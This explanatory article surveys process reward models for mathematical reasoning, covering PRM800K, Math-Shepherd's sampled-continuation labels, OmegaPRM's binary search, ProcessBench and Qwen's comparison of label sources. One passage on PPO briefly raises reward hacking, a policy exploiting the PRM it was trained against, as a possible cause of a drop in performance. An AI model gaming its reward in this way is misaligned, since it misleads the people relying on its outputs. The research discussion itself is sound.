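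With a pool of 100,000 solutions, training on half the labels matched the score of training on the full set, and training on 62.5% of them did slightly better (0.680 against 0.673 on a test of finding the first wrong step). A reasoning model produced the labels, so it remains unclear whether the saving would be as large with human labelers.

### Fresh exam questions

To test whether the PRM worked beyond MATH, Lightman and colleagues used questions from recent American AP, AMC10 and AMC12 exams that came out after the pretraining data was compiled. AP exams are end-of-course tests for advanced high-school classes, and AMC10 and AMC12 are mathematics competitions. Each method chose among 100 solutions per question.

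| Exam | Questions | PRM | ORM | Majority voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 86.7% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| AMC10/12 | 84 | 53.2% | 49.1% | 32.8% |
| All | 234 | 72.9% | 63.8% | 61.3% |

The text of the paper gives the total as 224, but the rows add up to 234. The ORM's four rows also imply 63.5% overall, not 63.8%. A chemistry score of 70.0% would fix that, so the 68.9% may have been copied by mistake from the row above.

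The PRM scored highest on every exam, which is good evidence that its lead on MATH didn't come from memorized problems. The ORM did worse than simple voting on all three AP exams and beat it overall only because of the AMC questions, which are the closest to its training data. On those questions, the PRM led the ORM by only about four points, or three or four questions. On calculus, it led by eight questions out of 45. These samples are small, but they suggest that the PRM's advantage on new material came largely from staying accurate where the ORM did not.

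Lightman and colleagues describe this as a modest shift from the training data. All the questions were technical and had checkable answers.

### A mistake that the PRM missed

Lightman and colleagues also published some of the PRM's failures. One was on a problem in which Alice and Bob each have a bag with five balls, one each in blue, green, orange, red and violet. Alice moves a random ball from her bag to Bob's, then Bob moves a random ball from his bag to Alice's. The task is to find the probability that the two bags end up with the same contents.

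The generator's solution starts well. Alice can pick any of five balls, and Bob then picks from six, so there are 5 × 6 = 30 equally likely outcomes. The bags match at the end only if Bob returns a ball of the color he received. The generator then counts five ways for this to happen, one for each color, and gets a probability of 5/30 = 1/6.

The mistake is in the count of five. Say that Alice moves her red ball. Bob's bag now holds two red balls, his own and hers, and the bags will match whichever of them he sends back. Each of the five colors therefore gives two favorable outcomes, and the answer is

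$$\frac{5 \times 2}{30} = \frac{1}{3}.$$

The PRM scored the faulty solution highly. The false step looks correct on its own because there are five colors. To catch the error, a reader has to go back to the problem and work out what is in Bob's bag at that moment.

In a similar published failure, a solution lists the terms of a sequence and concludes that it repeats every 12 terms, although the list shows it starting over at the eleventh. Lightman and colleagues note that the PRM occasionally misses counting mistakes like this.

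The PRM was much better at catching slips in algebra and arithmetic. Lightman said that a hard trigonometry problem might have 99 solutions with a slip and one without, and that the PRM could often find the one without. Giving the generator tools such as a calculator had not yet raised the score above 78%, which he thought was partly because the PRM was already filtering out most of the bad arithmetic.

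### The credit-assignment explanation

Lightman and colleagues argue that step labels help with credit assignment, the problem of working out which part of a long sequence was responsible for its result. If an ORM's training data contains a 15-step solution marked "wrong," the ORM has to infer from many other examples which step was wrong, whereas step labels identify it directly. On hard problems most solutions contain an error somewhere, so another "wrong" label for a whole solution adds little information.

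A rough calculation gives a sense of the difference. Take a problem that the generator solves 5% of the time, with solutions of ten steps. The average information in a right-or-wrong label is

$$-0.05\log_2 0.05 - 0.95\log_2 0.95 \approx 0.29 \text{ bits}.$$

If the first error is equally likely to fall on any of the ten steps, its location adds 0.95 × log₂ 10 ≈ 3.2 bits, about eleven times as much. Real errors cluster in predictable places, so the true gain would be smaller. For a problem that the generator solves 95% of the time, the location adds only about 0.17 bits on average, because there is rarely an error to locate.

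Answer labels can sometimes be enough, even though each carries less information than a step label. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that under certain conditions, learning from each solution's total reward is not fundamentally harder than learning from step rewards. Their method fits a reward to every step so that the rewards in each solution add up to its known total. Similarly, you could work out the prices in a shop from receipts that list the items but show only the sum, if you had enough receipts with different combinations of items.

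For a policy π, let J(π) be its true average reward and Ĵ(π) the average under the fitted step rewards. The error in the estimate is then at most of the order

$$|\hat{J}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \lesssim H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|R|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where H is the number of steps, n the number of solutions with a known total, |R| the number of candidate reward functions, and δ the accepted probability that the bound fails. C measures coverage, which is how much more often π visits some situation and action than the data did. Jia and colleagues conclude that any gap seen in practice probably comes from the algorithms in use and not from a basic shortage of information.

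This theorem challenges the idea that answer labels can't support good credit assignment, but it doesn't contradict the experiments. Under the bound, the required number of solutions can grow with the cube of the number of steps, so the practical gap could still be very large. The theorem also assumes that the total reward is the sum of the step rewards, which doesn't hold for final answers because an answer can be right even when a step was wrong. And if the "situation" is the full text so far, as is natural for a language model, two different partial solutions are never the same situation, so C can be enormous.

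The comparison changes again when the learner has to gather its own data. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) constructs a two-step problem whose reward depends on d features. A learner that sees the reward for each step needs a number of attempts that grows roughly with d², while one that sees only the total needs exponentially many. The paper also gives an algorithm that learns efficiently from totals when the problem has good coverage, so the size of the gap depends on the problem.

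Lightman and colleagues trained their reward models on fixed sets of solutions, which is closer to the setting of Jia and colleagues. The credit-assignment argument made by Lightman and colleagues is therefore best read as a claim about how much data each method needs. Lightman described it that way himself and said that an ORM with far more data might catch up.

### Why the 2022 study found a near-tie

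In small-scale experiments, a reward model trained on few step-labeled solutions does about as well as one trained on many answer-labeled solutions, and step labels do better only as their number grows. Lightman and colleagues use these curves to explain the near-tie that Uesato and colleagues found when they compared a small set of step labels with a very large set of answer labels.

The explanation is plausible, but there are others. The 2022 PRM started from the weights of the finished ORM, which would tend to make the two models more alike. The 2022 problems were also far easier. The Lightman et al. PRM led in all five difficulty bands, which suggests that difficulty is not the full explanation, though even the easiest fifth of MATH is harder than grade-school arithmetic. Repeating the small-scale experiment on GSM8K would have been more informative than comparing the curves. Model size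 is an unlikely cause, because the small models also benefited from step labels.

### Limits of the evidence

These results all concern choosing among finished solutions. Lightman and colleagues deliberately left out reinforcement learning, and a reward model that ranks a fixed generator's solutions well may do worse once a policy trains against it and shifts toward whatever scores highly. The human-labeled solutions also come from one generator, so they share a style and typical mistakes. Lightman and colleagues did not test the PRM on solutions by a different model.

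The experiments covered mathematics and, in the exam questions, a little physics and chemistry. Lightman and colleagues argue that process supervision has a "negative alignment tax," meaning that the safer method also performs better, but OpenAI's announcement, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), qualifies the claim with "at least in the math domain."

Contamination is another concern, because people often discuss MATH problems online. Lightman and colleagues removed the matches they could find from their own mathematical training text, but they could not rule out rephrased copies or copies in GPT-4's original training data. They argue that any contamination would help all three methods about equally. The exam results support this, as do the results on problems that the generator almost never solved and so had evidently not memorized.

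The worry has proved justified for later models. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and checked whether they could write the rest. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the remainder exactly for 54.6% of the problems, and Meta's Llama 3.1-8B did so for 3.8%. Both scored zero on a newer set of problems.

Anand (2026), in *How Much Is Left Matters*, audited this kind of test and found that it can raise false alarms, mainly when the missing words are few and easy to guess. But exact matches at the 60% mark produced no false alarms on 60 recent competition problems, and a signal specific to the Qwen2.5 models survived the corrections. Anand also searched the public training data of another model, OLMo 2, for 15-word passages from MATH-500, and found them for 183 of the 346 problems long enough to check. These findings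 are a reason to be careful with MATH-500 results for newer models, including newer PRMs, but they don't show that GPT-4 had memorized the test set in 2023.

Scores on MATH have also risen far above 78.2%. Vals AI's *MATH 500* (2026) lists Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 96.4%, xAI's Grok 4 at 96.2% and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 96.0% as of January 2026. The company has stopped running the test on new models. These models gave one answer per problem, while the 2023 result of 78.2% used a reward model to choose among 1,860 attempts per problem. Vals AI drew its own 500 problems from MATH, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but it grades answers with the program that Lightman and colleagues released alongside PRM800K.

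Human labels get more expensive as the mathematics gets harder. Checking olympiad solutions takes people who can work at olympiad level, and Lightman expected them to be hard to find and costly. GPT-4 could label the steps instead, but in July 2023 he called the evidence for that inconclusive. A base model would often label plainly false mathematics as correct. His small-scale experiments had shown only that a large PRM can be used to train a small one, and the large one had been trained on human labels.

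## Math-Shepherd: step labels from sampled continuations

Lightman and colleagues had to hire people who could follow competition mathematics. *Math-Shepherd* (Shao, Xu and colleagues, 2023) replaced these labelers with a language model that tries several times to finish the solution from a given step, and a program that checks the final answers. The model never judges the step itself. The team, which included researchers from Peking University and DeepSeek, labeled about 440,000 solutions this way. Later papers usually cite the work as Wang et al.

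### How the labels are made

Math-Shepherd defines the quality of a step as "its potential to deduce the correct answer." To estimate this potential, it gives a model called the completer the problem and the solution up to and including that step, and samples N continuations. This is a Monte Carlo estimate, one based on random sampling. The idea comes from game-playing programs, which can rate a position by playing many games from it to the end.

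Let $a_1, \dots, a_N$ be the final answers of the continuations from step i, and $a^*$ the reference answer. The hard label is 1 if any continuation is right:

$$y_i^{\text{hard}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a_j = a^* \text{ for at least one } j \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The soft label is the fraction that are right:

$$y_i^{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}(a_j = a^*).$$

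In an invented example, the problem is to find how many positive divisors 360 has. The correct answer is 4 × 3 × 2 = 24. The completer writes eight continuations from each step of a solution.

| Step | Right answers out of 8 | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 360 = 2³ × 3² × 5 | 6 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 2. Each divisor is a choice of exponent for 2, 3 and 5 | 5 | 0.625 | 1 |
| 3. The number of choices is 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

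Step 3 omits the possibility that an exponent is zero, and both kinds of label mark the step as wrong. The difference between 0.75 and 0.625 means very little, because it is only one continuation out of eight. If the completer's true success rate from a step is 70%, an estimate from eight continuations has a standard error of about 16 percentage points.

Researchers disagree about which label to use. Shao and colleagues saw no substantial difference and chose hard labels for convenience, because a language model can learn them by ordinary next-token prediction. Zhang and colleagues also found little difference on 3 million training samples, but hard labels did much better after they kept only the samples where a language-model judge agreed with the labels about where the error was. Their results got worse as they raised the number of correct continuations required for a positive label above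 one.

### Two ways the label misleads

A wrong step gets a hard label of 1 if the completer reaches the right answer from it even once. Sun, Du and colleagues (2025), in *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model*, show an example where step 6 contains an obvious error and the completer still reaches the right answer. They also sampled 1,000 steps from PRM800K and found that some of the steps people had marked wrong had at least one correct continuation.

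An example that Shao and colleagues present as a success has the same problem. An arithmetic sequence starts at 18, and its first six terms have the same sum as its first seven. The solution their PRM chose gives the sum of the first six terms as 108 + 30d, where d is the common difference. The correct sum is 108 + 15d, but the PRM scored this step 0.85. The error doesn't affect the answer if the solver gets the seven-term sum by adding the seventh term, 18 + 6d, to the six-term sum. The six-term sum then cancels, leaving 18 + 6d = 0, so d = −3. A competent completer would recover from this step nearly every time, so sampling more continuations would not expose the error.

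The opposite mistake happens on hard problems. A right step gets a hard label of 0 if the completer is too weak to finish from it. Increasing N makes this less likely, but it also gives the completer more chances to recover from wrong steps. Suppose that the completer recovers from a certain wrong step 10% of the time, and that it finishes from a certain right step on a harder problem 5% of the time:

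| Continuations | Chance that the wrong step is marked right | Chance that the right step is marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 34% | 81% |
| 8 | 57% | 66% |
| 16 | 81% | 44% |
| 32 | 97% | 19% |

Math-Shepherd compares its labels with the authors' own judgments of 160 steps from GSM8K. With a 70-billion-parameter completer, hard labels were 86% accurate at N = 4 but became less accurate as N increased, which the paper attributes to wrong steps being marked right. Soft labels kept getting closer to the human judgments as N increased. The 86% figure probably overstates the accuracy of the final dataset's labels, because that dataset used a 7-billion-parameter completer with N = 8 and also covered the much harder MATH problems.

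*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) evaluated labels from two newer completers on a test set that extends to olympiad problems, and found that 51.8% and 56.2% of them put the first error in the wrong place. Labels that placed the error too early were concentrated on problems the completer rarely solved. For the stronger completer, labels that placed it too late were concentrated on problems it usually solved.

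A better completer does not always produce better labels. In the Math-Shepherd experiments, larger completers gave better labels, and so did completers that had already trained on the questions. But newer models often correct themselves, and *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) identifies this self-correction as a source of inflated labels.

One remedy is to compare the completer's estimated success rate after each step with its estimated success rate from scratch. Sun and colleagues divide the first by the second and mark the step wrong if the ratio is 0.5 or less. If the completer solves an easy problem 90% of the time from scratch but only 30% of the time after a certain step, the ratio is 0.33 and the step counts as wrong. On a hard problem that it solves 10% of the time either way, the ratio is 1 and the step counts as right. With enough continuations,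 the hard label would probably mark both steps right. The ratio helps catch steps that lower the success rate, but it can't catch a harmless error like the one in the sequence problem.

Another option is to discard doubtful labels. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) shows theoretically that positive labels are least reliable when few continuations succeeded. This is compatible with the finding that a higher threshold gave worse results, because a higher threshold keeps the doubtful steps and relabels them as incorrect, including correct steps on hard problems.

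### A change in what "process reward" means

Math-Shepherd's labels estimate how likely a step is to lead to the right answer, whereas those of Lightman and colleagues record whether the step is correct. A high process reward therefore no longer means that a person would probably accept the reasoning. Math-Shepherd states its definition openly, but it keeps the name "process reward model" and compares its PRM directly with one trained on PRM800K.

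The soft label is closer to an ORM's label than to a human step label. The ORM of Uesato and colleagues labels every step with the result of the one solution it came from, which amounts to a soft label with N = 1. Math-Shepherd instead uses the results of several newly sampled continuations. Both methods need the same human input, a reference answer for each problem, and the extra information in Math-Shepherd's labels comes from computation.

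Lightman and colleagues gave two reasons for process supervision, that it helps locate errors and that it rewards reasoning a person has approved. Monte Carlo labels can still help locate an error, but nobody has read the reasoning they reward, which weakens the second reason. The method can be used wherever a program can check the final result, and two later studies, both named AgentPRM, apply it to agents.

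### Choosing among 256 solutions

To build the dataset, Shao and colleagues trained 7- and 13-billion-parameter generators on GSM8K and MATH, sampled 15 solutions per problem from each, and removed duplicates. That left about 170,000 solutions for GSM8K and 270,000 for MATH. They then trained a 70-billion-parameter reward model for GSM8K and a 34-billion-parameter one for MATH. Each solution's score was its lowest step score.

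They tested the reward models on 256 solutions per problem from three open-weight generators:

| Generator | Test set | Majority voting | ORM | PRM | PRM-weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-70B | GSM8K | 88.0% | 91.8% | 93.2% | 92.4% |
| Llemma-34B | GSM8K | 82.6% | 90.0% | 90.9% | 89.7% |
| DeepSeek-67B | GSM8K | 88.2% | 92.6% | 93.3% | 92.5% |
| LLaMA2-70B | MATH-500 | 39.4% | 40.4% | 44.5% | 45.2% |
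| Llemma-34B | MATH-500 | 44.2% | 43.7% | 46.0% | 47.3% |
| DeepSeek-67B | MATH-500 | 45.4% | 45.3% | 47.0% | 48.1% |

These scores are now only of historical interest, but the comparisons between columns are still informative. The PRM beat the ORM by about one point on GSM8K and by 1.7 to 4.1 points on MATH-500. The smallest MATH-500 lead is only eight or nine problems, but the PRM was ahead with all three generators. The studies that used human labels also found a larger lead on MATH than on GSM8K.

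As the number of candidate solutions grew, accuracy fell with 7-billion-parameter reward models but rose with 70-billion-parameter ones. A small reward model choosing among a large generator's solutions did worse than plain voting.

Math-Shepherd also reports that on MATH its PRM beat one trained on PRM800K. This doesn't show that sampled labels are better than human ones, because PRM800K contains GPT-4's solutions, which differ from those of the open-weight generators in the test, and Math-Shepherd's dataset was about four times as large. The paper gives both explanations. When Zhang and colleagues later compared label sources, PRM800K was much better for training a model to find errors.

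### Reinforcement learning with a reward after every step

Lightman and colleagues had left out reinforcement learning. Math-Shepherd tried it with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that makes well-rewarded outputs more likely through small updates. The ORM gave the policy one reward at the end of each solution, while the PRM gave it a reward at the end of every step.

As a simpler baseline, Math-Shepherd uses rejection sampling, which here means sampling eight solutions per question and training the model further on the ones it got right. The scores below are for one solution per problem, generated by always choosing the most likely next token.

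| Policy | Test set | Before | Rejection sampling | PPO with ORM | PPO with PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | GSM8K | 66.6% | 68.5% | 70.8% | 73.2% |
| LLaMA2-7B | MATH | 19.2% | 19.9% | 20.8% | 21.6% |
| Mistral-7B | GSM8K | 77.9% | 79.0% | 81.8% | 84.1% |
| Mistral-7B | MATH | 28.6% | 29.9% | 31.3% | 33.0% |

Step rewards did best in all four rows, beating the ORM by 0.8 to 2.4 points. Uesato and colleagues, by contrast, found that reinforcement learning against a PRM did no better than against an ORM. The studies used different algorithms, labels and models, so it's hard to say why their results differ. The experiment also didn't test PPO with the final-answer check itself as the reward, a comparison that later became important. Rejection sampling uses that check, but it is a much weaker training method.

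After PPO, the PRM was less useful for choosing among the policy's solutions. Before PPO, it beat majority voting on MATH-500 by 37.3% to 35.1% with Mistral-7B. Afterwards, it scored 41.1% to voting's 42.3%, although it still did better than voting on GSM8K. Shao and colleagues think the reward model was not good enough to supervise the improved policy. Reward hacking is another possible explanation, because the policy had trained against this PRM. However, the ORM also fell behind voting on MATH-500, and the policy had never trained against the ORM, so reward hacking probably doesn't fully explain the decline.

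### OmegaPRM: finding the first error by binary search

Sampling continuations from every step takes a lot of compute. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced OmegaPRM, an algorithm that needs less. Since a PRM needs labels only up to the first error, OmegaPRM uses binary search to find that error.

Suppose that a 16-step solution has a wrong answer and that its first error is in step 7. The search goes as follows, with eight continuations each time:

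1. From the end of step 8, no continuation is right, so the error is in steps 1 to 8.
2. From the end of step 4, at least one is right, so the error is in steps 5 to 8.
3. From the end of step 6, at least one is right, so the error is in step 7 or 8.
4. From the end of step 7, none is right, so the error is in step 7.

This takes 4 × 8 = 32 continuations, compared with 16 × 8 = 128 for sampling from every step. In general, with k continuations per test and M steps, it takes about k log₂ M continuations instead of kM.

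In practice, the saving is usually less than fourfold, because a step-by-step search can also stop at the first error, which in this example means stopping after step 7, with 56 continuations. Sun and colleagues found that, on 800 wrong solutions, binary search tested 37.7% fewer steps than step-by-step search and generated 44.5% fewer tokens. Their own version saved 64.4% of the tokens. It samples fewer continuations on easy problems and starts the search earlier in the solution on hard ones, where the first error tends to come sooner.

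A misleading result also does more harm in a binary search. If one continuation in the first test had recovered from the error, the search would have moved to steps 9 to 16 and missed the error at step 7. Luo and colleagues assume in deriving the method that such mistakes don't occur. To make these mistakes rarer, they sampled 32 solutions to each problem and dropped the problems that the model always or never got right.

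OmegaPRM also saves computation by storing continuations in a tree and reusing them, so a continuation with a wrong answer can become the next solution to search. The algorithm gives priority to wrong continuations from points where the success estimate was high, much as Lightman and colleagues looked for convincing wrong answers. It also gives priority to short continuations and to parts of the tree it has rarely visited. Each "step" is a piece of text about a sixteenth as long as the average solution, rather than a line of reasoning.

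With the same computing budget, the simple method produced 200,000 labels and OmegaPRM produced 15 million, which Luo and colleagues describe as a 75-fold gain in efficiency. They trained on 1.5 million of the OmegaPRM labels. The gain is in the number of labels, though, and the 15 million cover at most 12,000 problems. That averages over a thousand labels per problem, many of them on overlapping text. Duan and colleagues concluded from their own experiments that the variety of problems matters more than the number of step labels. Ding and colleagues found tree search inefficient at scale because each search has to wait for the previous one, and they got comparable results from plain sampling.

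According to the abstract, OmegaPRM raised a version of Google's Gemini Pro from 51% to 69.4% on MATH-500. Most of that gain comes from voting. With 64 samples per problem, plain majority voting scored 67.2%, and weighting the votes by OmegaPRM's scores added 2.2 points, or 11 problems. Weighting by a PRM trained on PRM800K gave 67.6%, and one trained on Math-Shepherd's data gave 67.2%, the same as plain voting. For Google's smaller Gemma 2 27B, the scores were 54.7% with plain voting and 58.2% with OmegaPRM. On GSM8K, OmegaPRM improved on plain voting by 0.9 points for Gemini Pro and 1.6 for Gemma 2.

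Luo and colleagues trained this PRM on soft labels. In their test of classifying steps as right or wrong, soft labels gave 70.1% accuracy and hard labels 63.3%. Zhang and colleagues found the opposite on filtered data.

### The cost compared with human labels

Math-Shepherd says that its method costs much less than human labeling, but gives no figures. Lightman and colleagues did not publish the price of PRM800K either, so only a rough comparison is possible.

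*OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (2023) points out that the work of labeling steps grows with the number of problems, the solutions per problem and the steps per solution, while automatic outcome labels need only one reference answer per problem. Monte Carlo labeling still requires all the step labels, but it produces them automatically.

Two later projects reported their computing time. Ding and colleagues produced 197,000 labeled solutions in 374.5 GPU-hours, or about two days on one machine with eight GPUs. Sun and colleagues labeled 50,000 steps in about 1,040 GPU-hours, or 260 hours on four GPUs. Each of their labels took far more computing time because they used larger completers and more continuations per step.

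For comparison, the PRM800K solution about the greatest common factor took a labeler nearly five minutes. If that was typical, labeling OpenAI's 101,599 solutions would have taken more than 8,000 hours of skilled work. One solution is a poor basis for an estimate. But a GPU-hour is also much cheaper than an hour of a mathematics PhD student's time, so the saving is probably large.

Part of it comes from leaving out checks that a person would make. Ding and colleagues sampled continuations only for solutions with wrong answers, because testing every step of a ten-step solution takes 80 continuations. If the model usually solved a problem, they treated every step of a solution with the right answer as correct, and they acknowledge that this misses errors in such solutions.

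Sampling also uses more tokens than at least one other automatic method. Duan and colleagues estimate that a full continuation takes about 625 tokens and assume that the average one, starting partway through a solution, is half as long. At eight continuations per step, labeling a ten-step solution takes about 25,000 tokens. A reasoning model that directly judged the steps of the same kind of solution used about 1,900.

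## Qwen's comparison of label sources, and a test for finding the first error

Math-Shepherd's PRM chose among finished solutions better than an ORM did, but that doesn't show whether it could tell a correct step from a wrong one. Two papers from Alibaba's Qwen team examined how well models do this. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test in which a model has to find the first wrong step of a solution. A month later, Zhang and colleagues used the test to compare PRMs trained on labels from sampled continuations, from a judge model and from people. The PRM trained on human labels was the best of the three at finding errors but the worst at choosing among finished solutions.

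### How ProcessBench works

ProcessBench has 3,400 solutions, 400 to problems from GSM8K and 1,000 each to problems from MATH and two olympiad-level collections, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Twelve open-weight models from the Qwen and Llama families wrote the solutions. Some of these models put a line break after every sentence and others wrote long paragraphs, so Zheng and colleagues had a language model re-divide each solution into logically complete steps. Half of the solutions in each set have the right final answer.

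The task is to identify the first wrong step in a solution or to report that there is none. In one case, the problem is to find the whole number n from 0 to 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. The solution correctly subtracts 360° to get cos 208°, but then uses the false identity cos θ = cos(180° − θ). The two sides have opposite signs, so the solution gets cos 28° instead of cos 152°. A model passes this case only if it identifies the third step as the first error. A PRM's answer is the first step that it scores below a threshold.

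The annotators had doctoral-level training in mathematics. Unlike OpenAI's labelers, they saw a reference solution, because without one they worked more slowly and less accurately on the olympiad problems. Three experts marked each solution. If they disagreed, a fourth and then a fifth joined, and Zheng and colleagues dropped the solution unless three of the five gave the same verdict. This removed about 30% of the solutions. Even among the faulty Omni-MATH solutions that remained, the first three experts had all agreed on only 48%. The dropped solutions are presumably the ones with the most debatable errors, so ProcessBench may be easier than checking unfiltered solutions.

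Among solutions with the right final answer, experts also found a wrong step in 3.5% on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH.

The score, F1, combines two accuracies. Let a be the share of faulty solutions in which the model names exactly the right step, and b the share of sound solutions in which it reports no error. F1 is their harmonic mean, which stays low if either one is low. The PRM that the Qwen team trained on PRM800K had a = 48.0% and b = 90.1% on the MATH problems, so

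$$F_1 = \frac{2ab}{a+b} = \frac{2 \times 48.0 \times 90.1}{48.0 + 90.1} \approx 62.6.$$

A model that never reports an error gets a = 0% and b = 100%, so its F1 is 0%, whereas a plain average would give it 50%. A PRM that marks the first error one step late gets no credit, even though it has correctly identified the solution as faulty.

### The same model trained on different labels

Zhang and colleagues first built a PRM using Math-Shepherd's labeling method. They took about 500,000 problems with known answers, sampled six to eight solutions to each, and labeled each step by sampling eight continuations from it. The resulting PRM had an average F1 of 40.2, compared with 56.5 for one trained on the much smaller PRM800K. Both did worse than majority voting in best-of-8 selection. These results led the team to compare label sources.

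Zhang and colleagues trained all the PRMs in the comparison from the same model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. They trained one on 860,000 solutions with continuation labels, and another on the same solutions with labels from a larger general-purpose model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which checked each solution step by step for the first error. A third PRM trained on 264,000 human-labeled samples from PRM800K. That dataset has only about 75,000 solutions, so the samples presumably include partial ones. A fourth trained on Math-Shepherd's published data.

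| Labels | Samples | GSM8K F1 | MATH F1 | OlympiadBench F1 | Omni-MATH F1 | Average F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations (Math-Shepherd's data) | 440,000 | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Continuations (Qwen's data) | 860,000 | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Judge model | 860,000 | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

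The best-of-8 figures are averages over seven mathematics and science test sets. Majority voting scored 66.2% on the same solutions, and a perfect selector would have scored 74.7%.

The fairest comparison is between the judge model's labels and those from Qwen's continuations, because only the labels differ. Training on the judge's labels gave an F1 that was 6.4 points higher on average and 20 points higher on OlympiadBench, but 13 points lower on GSM8K. On OlympiadBench, the PRM trained on Qwen's continuations found the error in only 12.7% of the faulty solutions and passed only 41.3% of the correct ones. The PRM trained on the judge's labels found the error in 24.7% of the faulty solutions and passed 97.1% of the correct ones. The first PRM's many false alarms would be expected if the completer often failed to finish hard problems and so gave correct steps a negative label.

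The human labels in PRM800K gave the best results on the olympiad problems, even though they cover only MATH problems and solutions by GPT-4. But PRM800K also differs from the other datasets in its problems, solutions and size, so the ten-point lead over the judge's labels can't all be credited to human judgment.

Zhang and colleagues take the rise from 28.9 with Math-Shepherd's continuation labels to 40.1 with their own as a sign that more data helps. I doubt that size was the main reason. Their first attempt used several times as many solutions as the set that scored 40.1, yet it scored only 40.2. Math-Shepherd's solutions and continuations also came from older and weaker models.

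### Why best-of-8 gave the opposite order

Best-of-8 reverses the order of Qwen's continuations, the judge and the human labels, but first and last are only one point apart. About two-thirds of that gap comes from a single test set, Minerva Math, where the scores were 41.9% and 37.1%. The rule for combining step scores matters nearly as much. The figures above use the product, and taking the lowest step score instead raises the PRM trained on human labels from 64.9% to 65.6%. Math-Shepherd's labels also came last on both tests. The safer conclusion is that best-of-8 scores barely distinguish PRMs that are 16 points apart on ProcessBench.

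Zhang and colleagues give several reasons for this. Best-of-N scores only the final answer, while a PRM is supposed to judge the steps. Suppose only one of eight solutions to an olympiad problem has the right answer, and that solution contains a false step. A PRM that detects the false step gives the solution a low score and selects one of the seven wrong answers, which lowers its best-of-N result. A PRM that misses the false step may well select the right answer and get credit for it. Such cases are common on Omni-MATH, where half of the right answers come with faulty reasoning.

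Most PRMs of the time overlooked false steps like these. ProcessBench has 521 solutions with a right answer and at least one wrong step. Averaged over the four problem sets, the PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's data located the error in 3.8% of them, and the one trained on PRM800K in 38.2%. None of the PRMs from other teams reached 30%. Missing this many errors does little harm to a PRM's best-of-N score and may even raise it.

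Zhang and colleagues also checked which step each PRM scored lowest, because that step largely determines a solution's score under both the product and the minimum rule. For four of the PRMs from other teams, including Math-Shepherd's, it was the last step in more than 40% of solutions. The last step usually states the answer, so these PRMs worked largely as ORMs. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to developers tuning their PRMs for best-of-N. Continuation labels could produce the same pattern without tuning, because a success estimate is most certain at the last step, where a wrong answer reduces it to zero.

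An actual ORM shows the same thing more clearly. A 72-billion-parameter ORM from Qwen scored 68.9% on best-of-8, almost the same as the 69.3% scored by the PRM of that size that Zhang and colleagues later released. But on ProcessBench, the ORM's F1 was 38.9 and the PRM's was 78.3. On best-of-64, with a slightly different group of test sets, the ORM scored 60.5% and the PRM scored 59.2%.

Zhang and colleagues recommend using only the last step's score for best-of-N when a PRM was trained on continuations, because a success estimate at that step already covers the whole solution. Their detailed results only partly support this. Switching from the product of all step scores to the last step's score improved the PRM they trained on Math-Shepherd's data from 64.3% to 65.4%. But RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B, also trained on continuations, fell from 64.9% to 63.1%, and Math-Shepherd's own PRM hardly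 changed.

### Consensus filtering

A completer can recover from a wrong step or fail after a right one, while a judge model can misread the mathematics. Because the two methods make different kinds of mistakes, Zhang and colleagues used each to check the other. They kept a solution for training only if both methods placed the first error at the same step or both found no error, which left about 40% of the 860,000 solutions.

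A PRM trained on this smaller set did much better on ProcessBench than one trained on all the continuation labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. Best-of-8 accuracy barely changed.

Agreement on a location is fairly strong evidence because it is unlikely to happen by chance. A nine-step solution has ten possible verdicts, so two labelers guessing at random would agree only one time in ten. The filter can't remove mistakes that both methods make, such as a false step that the completer recovers from and the judge overlooks. It probably also keeps a larger share of easy problems and obvious errors, because the two methods are more likely to agree on them.

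Zhang and colleagues' filter counts a step as wrong only if all eight continuations from it fail. Stricter rules did worse, probably because they mislabel correct steps in hard problems. Suppose the completer succeeds 30% of the time from a certain correct step. All eight continuations would fail about 6% of the time (0.7⁸), but a rule requiring at least four successes would mark the step wrong 81% of the time. The two methods would then disagree on many sound solutions to hard problems, and the filter would discard those solutions.

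### The models that Qwen released

For the final models, Zhang and colleagues started with about 3 million solutions, and the filter left about 1.5 million. These are the average F1 scores from January 2025, beside those of general-purpose models that received the solution and a prompt asking them to find the error:

| Model | Used as | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Judge | 61.2 |
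| GPT-4o | Judge | 61.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Judge | 71.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | PRM | 73.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | PRM | 78.3 |
| o1-mini | Judge | 87.9 |

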